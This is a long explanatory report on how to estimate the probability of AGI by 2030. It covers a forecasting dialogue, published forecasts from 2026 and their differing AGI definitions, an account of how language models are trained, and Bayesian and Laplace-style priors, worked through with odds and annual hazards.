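# Probability estimates for AGI by 2030 and how to justify a forecast well above 50 percent

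## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Most forecasters think it does not exist yet, and they disagree widely about when it will. A person's *timeline* is their probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. The probability of AGI by 2030 is the share of that distribution that lies before the cut-off.

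*Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) is a long written dialogue between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. They argued about Demski's claim that AGI within five years was more likely than not. Benson-Tilsen could follow many of Demski's points individually but could not see how they added up to 60 percent. He asked what anyone could see in current AI that made AGI within five years "more than a fair coinflip". He would also have disputed an estimate of 15 percent, but he would not have found it anomalous.

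Neither man defends 15 percent. Benson-Tilsen's own probability is around 1 percent or half a percent, as he wrote in the comments under the dialogue. The figure stands for an estimate that a well-informed person can hold without having to give a special explanation. He drew the boundary for such estimates loosely. If someone says 10 percent by 2030, he disagrees but finds little to discuss on that basis alone. At around 25 percent, he starts to think that two people should be able to find the source of their disagreement by asking what produced each number.

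Demski's figure is less settled than the challenge suggests. Benson-Tilsen reports it as around 50 percent by 2029 at the start of the dialogue, and later as 60 percent by 2030, which in context means July 2030. These figures need not conflict, since a later deadline can only raise a probability. Demski ended lower, at about 30 percent. The milestone matters more than the exact figure, and Benson-Tilsen describes it as "fast unbounded recursively self-improving general intelligence". Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A system could match skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work without setting off a fast or unbounded loop. Demski's event is therefore harder to reach than AGI as defined above, so anyone who gives it 50 percent by some date must give AGI at least 50 percent by the same date.

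### What a probability for a single event claims

A 60 percent probability of AGI by mid-2030 expresses how strongly a forecaster expects it, given what that forecaster knows. It cannot be a frequency, like one in six for a die, because nobody can rerun the five years to count how often AGI arrives.

One way to interpret a probability is as a betting price. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if AGI arrives by the deadline. Someone who thinks the probability is 60 percent should be willing to pay up to 60 cents for it, while someone who thinks it is 15 percent should be willing to sell it for 20 cents. A real bet on AGI would be awkward because money might be worth much more or much less afterwards, but the prices still show how far apart the two people are. Another way to assess forecasts is by their calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about six in ten of the events they give a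 60 percent probability will happen. One miss doesn't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, because even a well-calibrated one expects four in ten of their 60 percent forecasts to miss.

A forecaster can defend the claim that AGI *could* arrive by 2030 by describing one credible path and showing that nothing known blocks it. That defence works equally well for forecasts of 5, 15 and 60 percent, so it cannot justify choosing 60. A forecaster who says 60 percent is also claiming that there is only a 40 percent chance that AGI fails to arrive by 2030 for any reason, including trends that flatten, tests that overstate real ability, a missing idea, a shortage of chips or a deliberate pause.

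Suppose AGI by 2030 requires four steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones. To reach 60 percent overall, a forecaster must give each step a probability of about 88 percent, assuming the earlier ones succeed. Reaching 15 percent requires only about 62 percent per step. Separate routes to AGI would raise the overall probability, because only one has to work, and a good part of the dispute is about whether such routes exist.

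The gap between 60 and 15 percent can also be expressed as a difference in annual hazard, the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. With a constant hazard, 60 percent over five years needs about 17 percent a year, and 15 percent needs about 3 percent a year. A constant 10 percent a year gives only 41 percent after five years. Benson-Tilsen suspected that Demski was not assuming a constant hazard, but expected something specific to happen in that window and the yearly chance to fall sharply if it did not. Demski agreed that his probability was concentrated before 2030, chiefly because spending on computing power cannot keep growing at its present rate beyond then.

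Much public disagreement conflates the weaker claim with the stronger one. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes that people who warn of short timelines often mean that a transformed world within a few years has a decent chance and would matter enormously, while more cautious people reply that 10 to 20 years is likelier. Both can be right, and on Ord's own distribution both are. Demski's original estimate of 60 percent can't be reconciled with the cautious view in this way, because it makes early arrival the likelier outcome, though still far from certain. Cole Wyeth, a commenter on the dialogue, reserved "high confidence" for probabilities above 75 percent, and Demski replied that none of his own figures was high by that standard. Wyeth still thought 60 percent by 2030 was too high.

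### Why the number matters

Benson-Tilsen pressed the point because he thinks people working to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years, and too little into plans that need more time.

Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the writing, the publisher's delays and the time it needs to find readers. He gives transformative AI, by which he means AI capable of changing civilisation, about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. If the book is worthless in that case and keeps its full value otherwise, it retains 80 percent of the value he would have given it without considering AI. With the two disputed estimates, 15 and 60 percent, it would retain 85 and 40 percent of its value respectively. A doctorate,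 a new research field or a programme to train students faces a similar discount. Ord guesses that about half the time, someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it even after allowing for timelines.

How to divide effort between short and long timelines depends on more than their probabilities. A commenter on Ord's essay argued that most people should concentrate on short timelines because work aimed at them has more leverage, since the near future is both easier to plan for and more dangerous. On that view, even a fairly low probability of early AGI could justify a large share of the effort. The commenter also put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50 percent, so the conclusion did not have to rest on leverage alone.

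### How developers build present systems

The evidence in dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Such a model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. Its developers begin with *pretraining*, in which they feed the network text, mostly from the internet, and have it predict parts they have held back. A training procedure measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, then repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. To predict text well, the network has to learn a great deal about grammar, facts and patterns of argument. Demski thinks that because the text is human writing, pretraining can at best produce a model that does what humans can produce many examples of.

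*Training compute* is the number of calculations that go into training a model. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, last updated in October 2026, reports that training compute has grown more than fourfold a year since the start of the deep learning era. Each tenfold increase has brought a steady gain on many tests. Researchers call this observed pattern a scaling law, although nothing guarantees that it will continue. Under this pattern, each equal improvement in prediction requires compute to multiply again. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. *Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for these improvements in algorithms, and multiplying the two rates gives growth of about twelvefold a year.

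A freshly pretrained model continues text, which does not make it a useful assistant. Developers therefore show its outputs to human raters, who judge which are better, and adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. Demski points out that this limits the quality of the outputs to what people can recognise as good, which is usually higher than what they can write. In practice the outputs fall short of that limit, because raters often work fast and the company needs a great many ratings.

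The third stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and it matters most to the argument over 2030. Developers give the model a problem whose answer a computer can verify, such as a maths problem or a program that must pass certain tests. The model writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer. If the answer is right, training makes that way of reasoning more likely in future. Before 2023 this hardly worked, because models made so many errors that they seldom reached a right answer to reward. In 2024 OpenAI used the method to turn its GPT-4o model into o1, which scored 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and other people mostly cannot. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing. 80,000 Hours estimates that reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, up from a tiny fraction in 2024.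 The method is harder to apply to tasks such as business strategy, where answers can't be checked the way a proof can. Some skill does seem to carry over to other areas, since o1 improved at legal reasoning without any apparent training on it. Developers can also use AI to grade answers that can't be checked this way.

Two further techniques are used after training. The first is to let the model produce much more intermediate reasoning before it answers. When OpenAI let o1 reason for up to 100 times longer than normal, its accuracy on coding problems kept rising. GPT-4o could usefully produce roughly as much reasoning as a person could write in a minute, while o1 could produce roughly an hour's worth. The second is to run the same problem hundreds of times and take the most common answer. Both methods improve performance by using more computing power when the model is run, so a company can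 sometimes spend heavily today to get results that an ordinary query will deliver a year or two later.

The second technique is to build an *agent*. Engineers connect the model to a memory and to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, then run it in a loop. The model drafts a plan, uses a tool, revises the plan based on the result, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or gives up. Small errors compound in this loop. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish a 20-step task about 12 percent of the time, but at 99 percent per step it will finish about 82 percent of the time. This is one reason agents can look useless for a year and then become part of everyday work after what seems a modest improvement.

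### The strongest models in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new top models in November 2026, and which one leads depends on the test. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent composite of tests, with a score of 65. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. However, the newsletter FORSMILE notes in *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) that OpenAI chose the conditions and left out nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had handed over to a backup model. Anthropic's own results, collected in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), put Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of automation,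 by 53.9 percent to 51.4. The level all three companies have reached matters more here than the differences between them. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-6 Astra exhausted the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath in September, little more than a year after that tier's release. Yet at an 80 percent success rate, the best models can manage only software and research tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, and they do worse on messy work without a clear criterion of success.

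That unevenness is compatible with estimates of both 15 and 60 percent. Choosing between them depends first on what forecasters have published, what each of them counts as AGI, and how much evidence it takes to move from the lower number to the higher. It also depends on the trends in test results and task length, and on the doubtful step from tests to real jobs. Progress could be faster than those trends suggest if AI contributes to AI research, or slower because of a deliberate delay or limits on computing power and money. Benson-Tilsen objects that key ideas are still missing, which calls the whole extrapolation into question. A forecaster has to combine the arguments that hold up into one probability, and should be able to name the signs, visible before 2030, that would change it.

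## What published forecasts say and what each one means by AGI

Two forecasts published five months apart in 2026 differ by more than twenty years on when AGI will arrive. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that its expert panel's median date was 2050. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Their group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly takes over its own development. The two groups disagree about AI, define AGI differently, and attach different conditions to their numbers.

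### What each milestone requires

Metaculus, a website that combines many volunteers' predictions, runs two questions that show how much the definition of AGI matters. One asks when a "weakly general" AI will exist. To qualify, a single system must pass for human in a typed conversation, to the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an old competition. It must score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. It must do as well as the top quarter of students on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams. It must also learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

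The other question is about the "first general AI system". Its conversation test lasts two hours, and the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also average 90 percent on a wide set of exam questions, with at least 75 percent in every subject, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Finally, it must control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

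Neither list includes a test of whether a system could do a job. The model car requirement would exclude software that matched skilled people at all cognitive work but had no good robot to control. The SAT condition could exclude a very capable system on a technicality, because developers train their models on much of the internet, including old exam papers. In late July 2026, the median date on Metaculus was August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the first general system. So volunteers on one website thought one kind of "general AI" would probably exist by mid-2030 and the other probably would not.

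The Forecasting Research Institute sets a much higher bar for cognitive work, requiring AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that excelled at law, accounting and programming but was mediocre at running a company would not meet this definition. It might still meet the one used in this report, so AGI as defined here could arrive years earlier.

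Even careful definitions don't guarantee consistent answers. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2047. When the survey asked the same about every occupation, the forecast reached 50 percent only in 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. The researchers evidently interpreted the word "occupation" in different ways, and citing only one of the dates leaves out this inconsistency.

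The AI Futures Project avoids some of this confusion by forecasting several milestones separately:

- An *Automated Coder* exists when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it is what the group means by AGI.

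These milestones help to translate one forecast into another. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, like Demski's milestone, is harder to reach than AGI, so a forecaster's probability for it is a minimum for their probability of AGI by the same date. An AGI could almost certainly write software, so the probability of AGI by some date should not be much higher than the probability of an Automated Coder by then. A Superhuman AI Researcher is important because of what it could build next, but its probability sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for AGI, because it might do AI research superbly and little else.

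People often give timelines without saying which milestone they mean, so two people who both say "2028" may expect the same milestone in quite different years. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) lists several events that people count down to, including the first system with a particular ability, the end of human involvement in AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

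### The forecasts as they stand

Benjamin Todd's 80,000 Hours guide divides the future into three scenarios. In the fast one, companies build AI capable of transforming the world within the next few years, possibly as early as 2027. He gives this about 40 percent if there is no major pause. He gives 30 percent to the medium scenario, in which companies have not built such AI by 2029 and progress slows. An Automated Coder is still likely in the early 2030s, and AGI could follow one to ten years later. The last 30 percent covers everything else, including a long scenario in which AI becomes very good at clearly defined tasks but can't handle messy work that takes months. In that scenario, the world sees a lot of automation but otherwise looks fairly normal for decades.

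None of Todd's three scenario probabilities is a probability of AGI by 2030, and he cares more about what the systems can do to the world than about whether they count as AGI. He comes closest to giving such a probability when he says that anyone who puts AGI before 2030 below 10 percent is clearly overconfident, that his own number is significantly higher, and that AGI by 2035 seems more likely than not. He also warns that his scenario probabilities can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. For the fast scenario, that means a range of 15 to 65 percent, which contains both numbers Benson-Tilsen was comparing.

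The heads of AI companies mostly give dates or ranges instead of probabilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects AGI in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that AI would overtake humans at essentially everything within a few years if the current exponential trend continued. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but that statement doesn't forecast when it will.

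Anthropic has also predicted that "powerful AI" will exist by early 2027. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes such a system as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which is a higher bar than AGI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all, but argues that the prediction is too vague and lacks intermediate predictions that outsiders could check. It concludes that the prediction is unlikely to come true.

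The table leaves out forecasts that give no date or probability. A median date is the date by which the forecaster, or the middle forecaster in a group, thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
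| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Todd, for 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | AI capable of transformative effects | About 40% within a few years, a further 30% before 2036 | No major pause |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | 2026 | Human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median August 2028 | None stated |
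| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100, median 2050 | Median assumes arrival before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | June 2026 | The same | Median 2047 | Arrival before 2100 |
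| Ord | 2026 | AI capable of changing civilisation | About 20% within five years | None stated |
| Benson-Tilsen | 2025 | Fast, unbounded self-improving AI | About 0.5 to 1% by 2030 | None stated |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines better at every task | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | 50% by 2116 | Science continues without major disruption |

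The forecast in the top row is the most recent and the least settled. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had a median date for AGI of 2028 in April 2025. By January 2026 he had moved it to December 2030. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, then moved its medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier.

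In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes. Brendan Halstead's forecast in it shows how much judgement goes into the final number. The group's model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, a date close to Demski's deadline. Halstead thought this too confident, partly because the model might be missing something, and lowered it to 60 percent. Since that forecast covers only the automation of coding, his probability for AGI by then was almost certainly no higher.

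Three months later, all of the group's forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland's median for that milestone had been about 2030. The largest single reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was speeding up the work. Before the report, even the group's most aggressive forecast had implied less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers for November. Large revisions are reasonable when the evidence is that surprising, but the group's January, August and November forecasts are rather different as a result.

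Taken at face value, the November range supports a probability well above 50 percent for AGI by mid-2030. The milestone being forecast is harder than AGI and its cut-off is two and a half years earlier, so every forecaster in the group should give AGI by mid-2030 a higher probability than the table shows. The condition on the forecasts is a reason to lower the estimate, because a deliberate slowdown could delay AGI past mid-2030 even if the forecast is right about the technology.

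### From a panel's median to a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's numbers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, so half of the 80 percent falls before then.

The calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose that on a panel of three, Anna gives AGI a 95 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2050. Ben answers 80 and 90 percent, and Carla answers 50 and 50 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But their own probabilities for 2050 are about 29 percent for Anna, 72 percent for Ben and 25 percent for Carla, so the median is 29 percent. Some other answers with the same two medians would give a result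 above 40 percent.

Converting 40 percent by 2050 into a probability for 2030 requires a further assumption about how the probability is spread over the years. If the annual hazard is constant from the end of 2026, it is about 2 percent a year, which gives 8 percent by the end of 2030. Someone would put more of the 40 percent before 2030 if they had an easier milestone in mind or thought, like Demski and Todd, that the chance is concentrated in the years before growth in computing power slows. An estimate of 15 percent by 2030 for AGI as defined here is therefore quite compatible with the panel's answers, but 60 percent is very hard to derive from them, though some individual panelists may hold that view.

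### The dispute over "rapid progress"

An earlier result from the same panel seems more directly relevant to 2030. The Institute described three scenarios for that year. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but not transformative. The Institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent, leaving about half for a moderate scenario. Members of the public gave the rapid scenario 26 percent.

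A critic pointed out that panelists were asked which of three scenarios would best match reality, not whether each scenario would occur. If AI in 2030 fell well short of the rapid scenario but was closer to it than to the moderate one, "rapid" would be the right answer. The critic also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option, since it had AI doing much of the work of research assistants and software engineers. Panelists who expected less than that had no lower scenario to choose.

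A second problem was that the question asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Suppose every panelist is certain that 23 percent of their colleagues will choose "rapid" and the rest will choose "moderate". The average answer for "rapid" is then 23 percent, even though nobody thinks it could be the panel's most popular choice. One panelist admitted to misreading the question in this way.

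A member of the Institute's staff replied that the result should carry the "best matching" qualifier and promised to revise the report. Another participant thought the inaccuracy was slight. He argued that panelists can't have found the slow scenario wildly ambitious as a minimum, because they had not put most of their probability on it. The critic answered that this kind of argument could excuse a flawed question whatever the results were. The critic's point is fair, and nobody can now tell how panelists would have answered a better question. Their written comments suggest that they read the scenarios differently. One thought proper use of existing technology could already achieve the moderate scenario, while another thought it would take several more years of rapid progress on software tasks.

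The 23 percent figure therefore can't serve as a probability of AGI by 2030. It may overstate how many experts expect everything in the rapid scenario to happen. It may also understate the chance of AGI, because a system could match skilled professionals at nearly everything without curing cancer or writing a prizewinning novel.

### How much each group's opinion is worth

Company heads see unreleased models and internal results that outside forecasters don't, but they also gain when investors, customers and recruits believe that AGI is close. Their statements are weak evidence to the extent that they would have made them even if AGI were far off. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology more seriously. That motive is respectable, but it still gives listeners a reason to discount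 the urgency.

But his record doesn't look like simple salesmanship. In January 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away. By that December he said five to ten years, and in 2026 he shortened it to two or three. Someone who only wanted to create excitement would have had no reason to lengthen his estimate during an investment boom.

The AI Futures Project sensibly counts the views of people inside the companies as evidence about whether coding will be automated by 2029. If nobody there expected it, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some researchers do expect it must be some evidence in its favor. The group gives their opinion limited weight because many other researchers expect it to take longer. It also notes that the optimists say the same thing in private, where they presumably have less to gain from exaggerating.

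Independent forecasters and AI safety researchers have less money at stake, but they are self-selected, because a person who thinks AGI is fifty years away has little reason to spend a career predicting it or preparing for it. Todd observes that the people who know most about the technology seem to have the shortest timelines. Their knowledge may have persuaded them that AGI is near, but people who already expect AGI soon are also more likely to study the technology, and comparing opinions can't separate these two effects.

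These forecasters also learn from one another. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo lengthened one of his key estimates partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Todd cites the AI Futures Project in support of his fast scenario. In November, METR's report prompted many people to revise their timelines at once. Mowshowitz, who describes this general reassessment, thinks some people overreacted, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their rapid internal progress for months. When several people shorten their timelines in the same fortnight after reading the same report, their agreement adds much less support than if each had found separate evidence.

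Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was one of the people reassessing. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains in AI capabilities within the next year or two, though this forecast doesn't give a probability of AGI by a particular date. He also argues that developers should probably slow down now. His opinion deserves attention because he is experienced and his proposal would cost AI companies money.

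Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They have practised turning vague impressions into probabilities, and they are less likely to have built a career on AGI arriving soon. But most of their record comes from questions that resolve within a year or two, and few of them work with AI. In the Institute's panel, their median was three years earlier than the experts', so distance from AI research can't be the main reason the panel's dates are late. One likely reason is the high bar for AGI. Another is that the panelists answered in April and May, before METR's report.

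Knowing how AI systems work doesn't make academic researchers good at predicting when a milestone will arrive. The 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey suggests that many of them had no stable view. The survey was also done before developers had shown what reinforcement learning on checkable answers could do. Its date for "every task" still shows that, even before the most recent progress, experts gave AGI a real chance of arriving within decades.

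Many committed sceptics reject an argument for early AGI without offering a date of their own, so their views are harder to express as a probability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that AI inside OpenAI and Google handles much shorter tasks than influential forecasts implied. If he is right, a forecaster who relied on those forecasts should become less confident, but can't derive a new probability from this alone. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that current approaches would scale up to AGI. That question wasn't about dates, and someone who expects a new approach within three years could agree with the majority.

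Some well-known critics also have shorter timelines than their reputations suggest. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level AI. But according to 80,000 Hours, he said in 2025 that human-level AI was "several years" away and might not take decades. Benson-Tilsen is unusual in giving both detailed objections and a probability close to zero.

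### What the spread can justify

It is hard to call an estimate of 15 or 60 percent absurd given the published forecasts. An estimate of 15 percent is close to Ord's figure and compatible with the Institute's panel, while several members of the AI Futures Project would probably find 60 percent too low, provided nobody slows development. An estimate of 1 or 95 percent would need a much more specific defence, because it implies that most informed people who disagree are seriously mistaken.

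Averaging the forecasts in the table would not give a reliable probability of AGI by 2030, because they cover different events and rest on different assumptions about government policy, and some of the forecasters have influenced each other. The average would also depend on who published, so three more forecasts from the AI safety community would raise it and three from economists would probably lower it.

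Todd compares the situation to a plane that 30 percent of experts think will explode and 70 percent think will be fine. Nobody should conclude that the plane is safe, but the analogy supports taking precautions whether the probability of AGI is 10 percent or 60, so it isn't a reason to choose the higher number. To defend his number, Demski needed evidence that would look different if AGI were still far away, and enough of it to move a person from 15 percent to 60.

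## How much evidence separates 15 percent from 60 percent

To move from 15 percent to 60 percent, a forecaster needs evidence that is 8.5 times as probable if AGI arrives by mid-2030 as if it does not. The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. At 15 percent the odds are 0.15 divided by 0.85, or about 0.176. At 60 percent they are 0.60 divided by 0.40, or 1.5, which is 8.5 times as high.

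A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is short when written with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and 15 of them contain AGI by mid-2030. Suppose also that some observation would occur in 85 percent of those 15 futures but only 10 percent of the other 85. If we make that observation, 12.75 futures with AGI by mid-2030 and 8.5 without it remain, so the probability rises from 15 percent to 12.75 out of 21.25, or 60 percent.

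A likelihood ratio of 8.5 is substantial but not extraordinary. A medical test that catches 85 percent of cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy people has the same ratio for a positive result. The ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so three pieces with a ratio of a little over 2 each would also be enough.

Measured in odds, Benson-Tilsen's 1 percent was also further from 15 percent than Demski's 60 percent was. Going from 1 percent to 15 multiplies the odds by 17.5, about twice the factor needed to go from 15 to 60. Going from 1 percent to 60 multiplies them by almost 150. Demski's later drop from 60 percent to 30 divided the odds of early AGI by 3.5.

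### The gap as an annual hazard

If AGI has a constant annual hazard *h*, meaning the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, the probability that it doesn't arrive within five years is (1 − *h*)⁵. A 15 percent chance of AGI within five years therefore implies an annual hazard of 3.2 percent, and a 60 percent chance implies 16.7 percent. The probability that AGI has arrived reaches 50 percent after about 21 years at the lower hazard and in less than four at the higher one.

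Demski's hazard peaks before 2030, so some of his years must be riskier than the die, to make up for any that are safer.

### What past failure implies

Applying Bayes' rule requires starting odds. One source for them is the record of AI research, which began as a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 and had gone 69 years without producing AGI when the two men debated. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this kind of case. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

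Laplace's rule assumes that each year has the same chance of success, *p*, and that at the outset every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. So picture *p* as a number drawn at random from that range. Each year, draw another number in the same way, and count the year as a success if the new number is below *p*. The project fails for *n* years in a row only if *p* is the smallest of the *n* + 1 numbers. Each of them is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of this is 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of failing for *n* + *m* years is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second chance by the first gives the probability that a project with *n* failed years behind it will fail for another *m*, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance that it succeeds in that time is therefore

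*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

For five years after 69 failures, this is 5/75, or about 7 percent.

The rule's weakness is its starting assumption. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, notes that it gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten, which nobody should have believed in 1956. The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time, falling to 83 percent if each attempt lasts two years and rising to 99 percent if each lasts a month. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* removes this dependence by setting the chance of no success in the next *t* years, after *T* years without one, to 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). After 69 years without success, this gives a 6.8 percent chance of success in the next five, so the choice of unit hardly matters this late, although the excessive optimism at the start still does.

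### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A prior is a probability held before considering some body of evidence. Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a prior for someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is somewhat harder to achieve than AGI as defined here.

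He keeps Laplace's method but lowers the chance of success on the first attempt, or trial, from 50 percent to 1/*N*. On his preferred settings, the chance of success in the next *m* trials after *n* failures is then *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule.

When a trial is a calendar year, Davidson's central choice is 1/300, which gives a new research field about a 25 percent chance of reaching such a goal within a century. He bases this on comparisons with other fields, all of which he calls fairly weak arguments. Eleven major scientific and technological achievements on his list took a median of 75 years, and a notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year.

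With 64 failed years by 2020 and 16 more years to the end of 2036, the formula gives 16/379, which matches his published 4 percent. Laplace's rule gives 19.8 percent, which rounds to his figure of 20 percent, although the multiplication he prints has one factor too many.

The framework weakens a common argument against early AGI, that people have tried for decades and failed. On Davidson's central choice, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The chance is low because he already expected such projects to take a long time. The same failures would lower the estimate much more for someone who started with a high one.

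Counting each year as one trial makes 1960 and 2025 equally good chances to build AGI, although far more people and machines were at work in 2025. Davidson therefore also defines a trial in two other ways, as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years so far or as a 1 percent increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. If these inputs grow quickly, one calendar year contains many trials. AI publications had been growing by about 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for the number of American researchers in general, and this raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent. Computing power was growing faster still, and counting it raises the estimate to 15 percent. Part of that last increase comes from a later starting date, which leaves many of the failed trials out of the count.

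Davidson's overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent depending on inputs he considers plausible. The estimate falls to 4.6 percent if AGI has not arrived by 2025, which it hadn't. But his central case assumes that the largest training run grows about 22,000-fold between 2020 and 2036. At the fourfold yearly growth that 80,000 Hours reports, that increase would take just over seven years.

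A rough recalculation for mid-2025 to mid-2030, with fourfold growth throughout, gives about 6 percent on his central inputs for computing power. He also considers a version that starts the count at training runs matching two weeks of a human brain's computation and assumes even odds of AGI by the time a run matches all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolution. That version gives about 11 percent.

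| Source of the starting probability | Probability for the five years | Ratio needed to reach 15% | Ratio needed to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, counting years | 1.3% | 13 | 110 |
| Davidson, counting computing power from 1956 | 6% | 2.8 | 24 |
| Laplace's rule | 7% | 2.5 | 21 |
| Davidson, counting computing power from brain-sized runs | 11% | 1.5 | 13 |

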